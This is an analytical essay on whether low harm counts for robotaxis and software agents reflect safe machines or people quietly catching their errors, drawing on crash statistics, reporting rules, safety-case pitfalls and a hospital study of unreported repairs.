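# Whether an AI System's Clean Safety Record Reflects People Compensating for Its Errors

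## What a clean safety record can and cannot show

An AI system's safety record is the number of recorded harms, such as crashes, injuries or financial losses, relative to how far the system has driven or how much work it has done. Robotaxi companies publish such records for their driverless cars. An employer could keep one for a software agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools, files or accounts with limited supervision. The count may be low because the system seldom does anything dangerous, or because people around it notice its mistakes and act before they cause harm. Usually both are true to some degree, and the count alone does not show how much each contributes.

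Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a small, well-documented case of people compensating for a machine's error. In October 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo was testing its cars on freeways but had not cleared all of them to drive there. On a rainy Saturday morning that month, a routing error sent an uncleared car with a passenger onto US 101 in San Francisco, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 meters past the on-ramp, where the road has no shoulder.

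Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, two buses and two cars came off the ramp and passed the stationary Waymo on the left without incident. Then a white SUV came off the same ramp, pulled left and struck a pickup truck that was already in the left lane. The pickup went out of control, broke through the barrier and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital. Nothing hit the Waymo, and it drove on afterwards.

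Until that collision, the stop had added nothing to Waymo's crash record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects crash reports from companies running automated vehicles, defines a crash as a "physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property, with actual or alleged damage, injury or death. The definition also covers a vehicle that contributes to an impact without being part of it, as the stationary Waymo did, but not a bus that steers around an obstacle. The public knows about the first four vehicles only because a fifth crashed and Waymo had to describe what led up to the crash.

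Waymo's initial report, as copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the car's path up the ramp but doesn't mention a routing error. The form also has "Yes" in the field for whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Companies can correct these filings later, but someone relying on this one would learn a good deal about the collision and little about the mistake that came before it.

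A Waymo made a similar stop in Miami in early March 2026, according to a rider's Reddit post that Understanding AI quotes. The car reached the edge of its mapped service area, braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, nearly twenty times as long as the car on US 101, until a tow truck removed it. Several drivers had to swerve, but none of them crashed, so a count of crashes would leave out the Miami stop.

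### Compensation and the people who provide it

*Compensation* is any action by a person that stops an AI system's error from causing harm, whether or not anyone records the action. The *underlying error rate* is how often the system makes an error that would cause harm if nobody intervened. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that people stop in time.

Even in the US 101 case, the catch rate depends on how errors are counted. Drivers caught four out of five if each arriving vehicle is a separate dangerous encounter, but none if the whole stop is one error, because it ended in a crash. Either count is defensible, but anyone estimating a catch rate has to choose one and use it consistently.

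A mistake can also be harmless through luck, so a lack of harm is not by itself evidence that somebody stepped in. If the Waymo had stopped on an empty road and moved off before anyone arrived, it would have caused no harm, even though nobody had compensated for its error.

Compensation comes from four kinds of people, and public records cover them unevenly.

The most visible form of this help is a supervisor at the controls, such as the safety driver in a test car or an employee who approves each command before a software agent runs it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced an annual report that covers test mileage and the incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. Companies testing autonomous vehicles must also report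 any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, and the California DMV (2026) had received 915 such reports by January 9 of that year. A takeover that prevents a collision should therefore appear in the annual report but not in the collision reports.

Remote staff are harder to see. They provide what the industry calls remote assistance, responding to a vehicle's requests for help or guiding it when its software has low confidence. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. He gives the example of a car whose software has low confidence about whether a traffic light is red, so a person elsewhere decides. If that person decides correctly, there is no crash to count. The person may be far away. After a Waymo struck a student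 in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, investigators at the NTSB, the US transport accident board, found that a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, had called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The agent belonged to the same remote workforce, though in this case the help came after the student was struck.

Bystanders who compensate for an AI system's errors never agreed to do so. The drivers who steered around stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco and Miami had no training for it and no contract with the company. No one routinely asks such bystanders afterwards what they did.

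The last group is the people downstream, who check or repair what a system produces. They matter most for software agents, because an agent's output often sits for a while before it can do damage. A colleague reads the agent's code before release, a bookkeeper corrects an invoice, or a customer spots a wrong charge and gets it reversed. The customer's case is borderline, because an hour on the phone may count as a harm averted or a small harm suffered, depending on how the record-keeper defines harm.

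### One number and two unknowns

The three quantities fit together in a simple formula:

recorded harm rate = underlying error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The rate of harm is h = e(1 − c), where e is the system's underlying error rate and c is the catch rate, the share of errors that people catch before they cause harm. A complete safety record gives h but not e or c, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Any error rate at or above h fits the record, provided that the catch rate is c = 1 − h/e. The error rate must therefore be at least h, but the record sets no upper limit on it.

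Suppose software agent A makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million tasks and people catch 99.9 percent of them, while agent B makes 2 and people catch half. Each causes one recorded harm per million tasks, so a buyer comparing their records could not tell that agent A makes 500 times as many dangerous errors.

The agents separate once the catch rate moves:

| Share of dangerous errors that people catch | Agent A, harms per million tasks | Agent B, harms per million tasks |
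|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 2 |

If A's catch rate falls to 90 percent, which most people would consider good, A causes 100 harms per million tasks, a hundredfold increase. B causes 2 per million with no human help.

Small lapses by A's helpers also matter. If they go from missing one error in 1,000 to missing two, their catch rate drops only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, but the harm doubles. A manager probably wouldn't notice that change by watching people work. Doubling the share of errors that B's helpers miss would also double the harm, but it could rise no further because they would then be missing every error, whereas the harm from A could rise a thousandfold.

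A clean record does not settle the matter either. If harms occur independently, each agent has about a 37 percent chance of completing its first million tasks without causing any. More tasks would narrow the uncertainty about h, but they would not help separate e from c as long as the people around the agent kept behaving the same way.

The formula uses a single catch rate, c, but people presumably catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, so c is an average that will shift if the mix of errors does. The formula also assumes that people only reduce harm, when they can also cause it. In January 2026, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep in Atlanta with one hand resting on the steering wheel. Understanding AI reports from the company's filing that this kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Koopman makes a related point that if a remote worker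 misjudges the color of a traffic light, the car's software cannot reasonably be expected to correct the answer. Adding terms for these effects would add more unknowns, while the record would still provide only one number.

A second kind of measurement would help, such as a count of the errors people caught, a direct test of how reliably they catch them, or one of the surrogate safety measures that road researchers use to judge danger from events that did not end in a crash.

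### Why the difference matters

A and B do equal harm as long as A's helpers keep catching 999 errors in every 1,000, so it hardly matters which agent a company has if conditions never change. But operators use safety records to justify removing people, adding machines, or moving into places where people behave differently, and any of these changes can lower the catch rate that produced the record.

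Removing people is the most direct case. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, list malfunctions that have occurred in production vehicles, including uncommanded acceleration, significant braking lag and loss of headlights. A human driver can keep many such faults from causing a crash, but without a driver the automated system has to manage them. A component can therefore have a good history in ordinary cars partly because drivers coped with its faults, and that part of its history does not carry over to a car without a driver.

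If the same remote staff cover a growing fleet of robotaxis, each car gradually gets less of their attention. Koopman worries in particular about a power outage or similar event that leaves many cars needing help at once. A larger fleet also encounters more unusual situations, and Koopman cautions that it can't rely on luck to keep incidents harmless.

Announcements that a self-driving service is expanding to new places tend to be accompanied by its existing crash record. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* covered Waymo's freeway launch and its plans for cities including London and Tokyo alongside the company's favorable comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo had built that record before it took the public onto freeways. Drivers who meet a stopped car at freeway speed have less time to react than drivers on a city street, so there is no strong reason to expect drivers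 to compensate for the car's errors at the same rate in both settings. The rate could be higher in some new places, but the old record gives little indication either way.

California's dispute with Waymo in November 2026 involved much the same distinction. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company had suspended freeway service that spring over its cars' behavior in construction zones, then resumed it in the summer after updating the software. Effective November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three that had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another that had moved to pass highway patrol cars while officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports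 that Waymo emphasized that the construction-site incidents involved no injuries or collisions, while the DMV pointed to "recurring incursions" by the company's vehicles.

Both statements can be true, because Waymo was referring to recorded harm and the DMV to errors that might have caused harm. The DMV's position seems the better guide to future risk, since a car that repeatedly drives into road works will eventually do so when a worker is in its path. But a handful of incidents, one of them known mainly from a popular video, is not enough to establish an error rate. The absence of injuries also doesn't show that anyone compensated for the errors. Road crews may have jumped clear, the cars may have slowed in time without help, or the lane may have been empty.

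There are three main ways to interpret such records. The first is that a long record with few harms mostly reflects a safe machine, as in Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The second is that the record is clean because people compensate for the machine's errors. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) raises this concern, describing the operating history of many systems as "filtered by human control actions". The third is that people and machine form a single system, which should be judged by how much harm it causes under actual working conditions.

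## The view that the record shows a safe machine

The simplest explanation for a low crash count is that the machine drives well. Waymo offers the best test of this, because it runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States and publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Its American competitors release little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

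### An outside comparison with human drivers

The fullest recent outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxi crashes came from reports that companies file with NHTSA, and the human drivers' crashes came from police records in Arizona, California and Texas. Waymo and the Federal Highway Administration supplied the mileage. The comparison excluded freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

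The two sets of crashes were reported differently. During those years, a robotaxi company had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, whereas more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers dealt with this by reading the reports one by one. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from all operators. They discarded about a quarter because the incident happened off the public road, a person was driving, or the incident was too minor to count as a crash.

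For the remaining 736 incidents, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. An inflated airbag always counted as a "yes", but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not. An answer stood if at least two of the three authors agreed on it, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents and treated every "maybe" as a "yes". Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of the 159.

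This method is subjective, as the authors acknowledge, but only a great deal of misjudgment would overturn the result. The reports mention some police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases. Counting every incident with police involvement would therefore give about 180 crashes across all operators instead of 159.

The 64 Waymo crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

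Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, and the two Austin crashes are too few to mean much. The overall figure doesn't seem to result from where the cars drove, even though Phoenix supplied more than half of Waymo's miles. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 0.33 times as many.

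Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That last figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The results differ a good deal by type of crash:

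| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.04 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 0.18 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 0.52 |

The expected number of injury crashes depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use about 1.3. Waymo raises the police count to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure covers a wider area, including Oakland and other places Waymo did not serve at the time. Waymo has 90 percent fewer injury crashes than expected under its own benchmark and about 76 percent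 fewer under the IIHS one, so anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a car without occupants has fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's California miles are still driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates are also down by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. This is a good answer, and the empty seats probably account for some of the reported fall in injuries but not most of it.

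### Who hit whom

Both comparisons count every crash that involves contact with a moving Waymo or one stopped in traffic, whoever caused it. If a drunk driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, that crash is counted. Defenders of the record can therefore argue that it understates how well the cars drive.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 somebody ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four, including the child struck in Santa Monica and a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out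 of a moving car and had his foot run over.

Most of these crashes plainly began with somebody else's mistake, but who was at fault is a separate question from whether people compensate for the car's errors. If a Waymo brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, a police officer may well blame the driver behind. But that driver also failed to compensate for the Waymo's error, and other drivers in the same position may have avoided a crash.

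In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and in one it stood in a line of stopped cars. Strange driving by the Waymo is unlikely to explain those 25. It is harder to rule out from the reports of the other 23, in which the Waymo was moving (13), yielding (6), or stopped for a passenger (4). Understanding AI identified a couple of possible cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. One Waymo had stopped after detecting an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

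Waymo wrote the accounts behind this breakdown, and there is some evidence that the wording of such accounts affects how crashes are classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read crash narratives from all the robotaxi operators and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The reports also record the point of contact in separate fields, which indicate that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes. The model agreed in only 7 of those. Its answers tended to follow the company's framing, even though Jang had told it to use only the geometry of the collision. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but they rely on the same narratives.

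Crash rates are better evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40 percent less often than into the back of a human-driven car, and that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often. If Waymos often braked or stopped in ways that forced the drivers behind them to react late, most of those drivers would avoid a crash but some would not, and Waymos should then be hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars, rather than less.

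Both results rest on few crashes, 2 for the 91 percent and 13 for the 40 percent. The confidence interval for the second ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the study does not establish that Waymos get hit from behind less often than other cars. It does make it unlikely that they get hit much more often, which is what the argument depends on. Waymo later counted 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where 169 were expected. This supports the same conclusion with far more data, although the count combines crashes in which the Waymo was in front with those in which it was behind.

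Jang found that the ratio of striking to being struck in the more serious rear-end crashes was 0.121 for automated cars, against 1 for human drivers. The low ratio could reflect safer driving, but it could also reflect abrupt braking. A car that brakes too hard is struck from behind more often, which lowers the ratio without any improvement in its own driving. To check for this, Jang looked at how often the automated car was stationary when hit and found nothing unusual, with 52 percent for automated cars and 65 percent for human-driven cars. This check seems weak, since a car hit during a hard stop would often still be moving. The rates per mile are more informative.

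Slower roads are another possible explanation for the low rate of rear-end strikes, because drivers at low speeds can more easily stop behind a car that does something odd. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 percent of the human crashes. Police records gave no speed limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes, so the true gap may be smaller. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for both groups, so it is hard to say how much of the 40 percent slower roads explain.

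### How much compensation it would take

People compensate for human drivers' mistakes too. Someone drifts across the center line and the oncoming driver moves over, or someone pulls out without looking and the driver behind brakes. These rescues lower the human crash rate, just as rescues of Waymos lower Waymo's. Rescues of Waymos therefore count against the record only if people save Waymos more reliably than they save each other.

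The formula from the previous section, h = e(1 − c), shows by how much. Dividing Waymo's rate by the human one gives

(e for Waymo ÷ e for humans) × (share missed with Waymo ÷ share missed with humans) = 0.32

If Waymos and human drivers made dangerous errors equally often, the first fraction would be 1 and the second would have to be 0.32. Other road users would have to fail to avoid a crash less than a third as often after a Waymo's error as after a human driver's. For instance, if they fail after one in 100 dangerous errors by human drivers, they could fail after only about one in 310 by Waymos. If Waymos made dangerous errors twice as often as human drivers, the limit would be one in 625. At the top of the confidence interval, 0.40, the limit for equal error rates would be one in 250.

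Raising the catch rate from 99 to about 99.7 percent means preventing two thirds of the crashes that ordinary care lets through. Many of those crashes presumably involve people who are looking at a phone, have been drinking or are going too fast, and who are poorly placed to take extra care around a Waymo. Waymos are easy to recognize, so drivers may well treat them differently, but a threefold difference in failures would be a very large effect.

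Other people can rarely prevent a single-vehicle crash, such as a car hitting a pole on an empty street, so these crashes are particularly useful evidence of how safe the car itself is. Waymo does best in this category, with 2 injury crashes against 72 expected. Jang finds that single-vehicle crashes also make up a smaller share of the total for automated cars than for human drivers, under every definition tried. This is partly because software doesn't drink or fall asleep, which makes the car itself safer.

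The calculation wrongly treats other road users as the only source of help. Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff, which human drivers do not have. Waymo calls this remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to grow safely. Remote staff can do little about a collision that develops in a second or two, which suggests that the software is mostly responsible for avoiding those. But crash rates cannot separate the software's contribution from the staff's.

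The other weakness is that 0.32 is an average over every kind of error. A Waymo could be far safer than a human driver at intersections and more dangerous in where it stops, and the average would mostly reflect the intersections. Nearly every mistake that Understanding AI attributes to Waymo in the 78 crashes was excessive caution, usually stopping in a bad place or for too long. People might be compensating for a large share of those errors without much effect on the overall ratio.

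Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle the situations human drivers handle. It does not consider the possibility that people are compensating for the cars' errors. Its argument may be right for most situations, but low crash rates do not show that the cars can handle the uncommon ones that other people or remote staff handle for them.

### What a run without harm can prove

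The number of trials limits what a clean record can establish, regardless of who deserves the credit. If no harm occurs in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

If each trial causes harm with a small probability p, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so any rate higher than 3/n would produce at least one harm more than 95 percent of the time. A software agent that completes a million tasks without a recorded harm may therefore still cause up to about three harms per million tasks.

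In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, so the rule puts the upper limit at 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. The human rate on the same kinds of road was about 0.022. The record is therefore compatible with Waymos being in fatal crashes nearly three times as often as human drivers. Human drivers would have had only about one such crash over that distance, so having none is weak evidence that Waymos are safer.

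Kalra and Paddock made this problem well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods.

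The lower end of that range is easy to reproduce. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of road deaths at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. At that pace, the company would need well under two years to drive 273 million miles, a distance that looked out of reach in 2016.

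Waymo's record is not free of deaths, however. Understanding AI notes that in September 2025 a motorcyclist struck the rear of a Waymo as it was entering a parking lot, landed in front of another car and later died. The rule of three therefore does not apply, because it requires a count of zero. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and instead reports them together with serious injuries.

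Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles than ruling out a worse record. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. To distinguish that gap from chance, the fleet would have to drive about 6 billion miles, over which roughly 70 deaths would be expected at the human rate. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

The statistical problem is largely solved for injuries. Waymo's benchmark predicts about 1,000 injury crashes over the distance its cars have driven, and they had fewer than 200, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the result is a poor guide to conditions in which the cars have driven little. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little or no snow.

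### Other operators and missing events

Teoh and colleagues rightly warn against extending Waymo's results to driverless cars in general. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate without published mileage. They judged the Cruise car to be the likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo, but both percentages are based on small numbers of crashes.

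Avride gives a clearer reason for caution. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a federal inquiry that began in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA said Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to correct their software. In the period Understanding AI examined, Tesla had reported no injury crashes since July 2025, but it redacts nearly everything of interest from its reports, including the account of what happened.

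Companies can do that because a federal rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), lets them request confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. The order covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or is taken to the hospital, if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck, if an airbag inflates, or if a vehicle is towed. They report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

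The order does not require reports of mileage or of events that ended without a collision, such as the Miami stop. NHTSA confirmed in a May 2026 notice that the reporting duties apply only to the crashes the order covers. The agency can consider other incidents when it investigates a defect, but it has to learn of them some other way.

Crashes that a robotaxi provokes between other vehicles also count, but the company has to report them only once it has notice of them. A stationary robotaxi with cameras on every side will probably record a collision next to it. One that brakes oddly and drives on may be a block away when the vehicles behind it collide, and the crash will go unreported unless somebody connects it to the robotaxi.

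Waymo's main comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even when the company has reported them. The collision beside its stopped car on US 101 is therefore in the federal files but not in the 82 percent figure. Waymo has a fair reason to exclude these crashes, because police records do not list a human driver who causes a crash without being hit. Excluding them on both sides does not bias the comparison if Waymos and human drivers provoke them equally often. Only 2 of the 78 serious crashes were of this kind, so including them would barely change Waymo's total, but there is no equivalent figure for human drivers.

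## The view that people are carrying the record

People who hold the second view think crash counts leave out errors that are common or serious enough that a good record partly reflects the people around the machine compensating for it. They rarely dispute the count itself, but they object to what companies and regulators infer from it, particularly when the plan is to involve fewer people.

### Situations that people avoid

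The best-known version of the argument as applied to vehicles is the human filter pitfall, which comes from a catalog of faulty safety arguments in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation Paper* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). The catalog draws on safety cases that the three had encountered in their work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The pitfall concerns cases that rely on a component being "proven in use", meaning that it has worked for years in ordinary cars and so should be safe in a driverless one.

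*The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Human drivers usually slow down for such curves, so the system seldom has to brake hard in one, and years of field data might not reveal the weakness. A driverless car that took the curve as fast as its tires allowed, without slowing for the limited view ahead, would encounter the problem. The example is hypothetical and does not show how often real components have such hidden weaknesses.

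A driver who slows for a curve prevents the braking system from making an error, rather than catching one after it happens. In the formula h = e(1 − c), this lowers the error rate e but doesn't change the catch rate c. So even a company that logged every error people caught could underestimate how often its system would fail in situations that people now keep it out of.

Something similar can happen with software agents. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes the users of an AI scheduling agent called Leo. It booked one user a coffee meeting for 11 p.m. on a Saturday and sent another user's client three copies of the same invitation. After a year, most users were arranging their important meetings themselves and giving Leo only those where a mistake would do little damage. Leo's record of serious mistakes would probably have improved over that year even if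 its software had not changed.

Other failures occur but go unrecorded. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) points out that reporting takes time and brings little reward, so people tend not to report failures with minor consequences. Redundancy makes the typical failure minor. A person who stands by to correct a machine is a form of redundancy, and doing that job well leaves less to report.

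*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* arrives at the same expression, e(1 − c), for test cars by treating the car and its safety driver as one system.

The human filter applies less strongly to Waymo than to the braking system. Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles with no driver inside to slow down for curves, so the record includes how the software handles them. Any human help had to come from outside the car, such as Waymo's choice of streets and weather or other people's reactions to its cars.

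### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over in abnormal conditions. Those are often the hardest parts of the job, and the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

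On this view, the amount of human help can be a misleading measure of a machine's independence. Suppose a robotaxi fleet asks remote staff for help 100 times per 10,000 miles. In 99 of those cases the car is stuck behind a delivery van, and in one it is about to enter a flooded road. If the company improves the software so that cars can get around vans by themselves, requests for help fall by 99 percent, but people still prevent as much harm as before.

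Bainbridge's paper presents an argument, not a measurement. How much people contribute to safety as the system improves depends on which problems engineers solve first. If they fix the dangerous cases before the annoying ones, people's contribution will shrink faster than the number of requests. Robotaxi companies have good reasons to work on the dangerous cases, but those tend to be rare, which makes them harder to find and test.

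In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be held responsible for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system involved. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest person takes blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

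Blame of this kind can distort a safety record. When a person fails to catch the machine's error, the harm may be recorded as human error. An auditor who then excluded every accident attributed to human error would exclude these cases too.

Waymo's main comparison avoids this problem because it counts every crash with contact, regardless of fault. Workplace records may be more vulnerable, since the employee who approved an agent's action is an obvious person to blame. But people can also shift blame onto AI. In the Work AI Index, 28 percent of workers admitted to having blamed AI for a mistake of their own.

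### Why repairs go unreported

The best evidence that people keep fixing a system's failures without telling anyone comes from a hospital study that had nothing to do with AI. In *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They chose every hospital except the first for its reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain what they found.

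The nurses encountered 194 failures in that time. The study calls 166 of them problems, meaning that something the nurse needed, such as a medication or a doctor's order, was missing, late, broken or wrong. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody had done incorrectly or unnecessarily.

For 93 percent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue the patient's care, without telling the people responsible or looking into the cause. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues, which may have left that unit short.

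Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as doing more if the nurse merely drew attention to the failure, for instance by mentioning it to a manager. Even by this generous standard, only 7 percent of responses qualified. The nurses met about six or seven failures per eight-hour shift, so the organization would have heard of roughly one every two shifts.

The nurses weren't careless, and most of those whom the researchers watched for an entire shift stayed late without extra pay. Tucker and Edmondson explain the silence by a feedback loop:

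1. A nurse patches a problem and can get on with caring for the patient, which is satisfying. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed this said so.
2. Patching takes time, which leaves less for finding the cause. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to failures that the hospital could have removed.
3. Nobody removes the cause, so the problem comes back and another nurse patches it.
4. The unit appears to be coping until the nurses burn out, which makes them still less likely to pursue causes.

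Managers tended to reinforce the loop. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and one said anything small would get the reply "Solve it yourself." In the Harvard Gazette (2002), Tucker said hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures." The article adds that the most experienced nurses were especially good at getting around problems. If so, a hospital that lost those nurses would also lose a protection it may not have known about.

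The study is strong evidence that capable people repair failures without reporting them, but it shows much less about how much injury they prevent. Missing linen is a nuisance. Some of the missing medications could have mattered more, but the study does not estimate what would have happened if nobody had found them. Tucker and Edmondson attributed 39 percent of the 28 errors to the observed nurse and 43 percent to processes that led to unnecessary work. Only 18 percent, or about five, were other people's mistakes that the nurse had to deal with. Those five are the closest match to a person correcting a machine, and one example is a patient's diet that an earlier shift had entered wrongly in the computer.

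### What robotaxi companies did and did not disclose

Robotaxi companies, unlike the hospitals, could count much of their human help fairly easily, because requests to remote staff pass through the companies' own computers. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published at the end of March, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

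The seven companies were more open about who the staff are. Waymo is the only one with remote assistance staff overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis. About half are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a local driver's license but not an American one. At the other companies, all remote assistance staff held a US license except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

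The companies' figures for the delay between car and staff varied widely. A dash means that Markey's office published no figure.

| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
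| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

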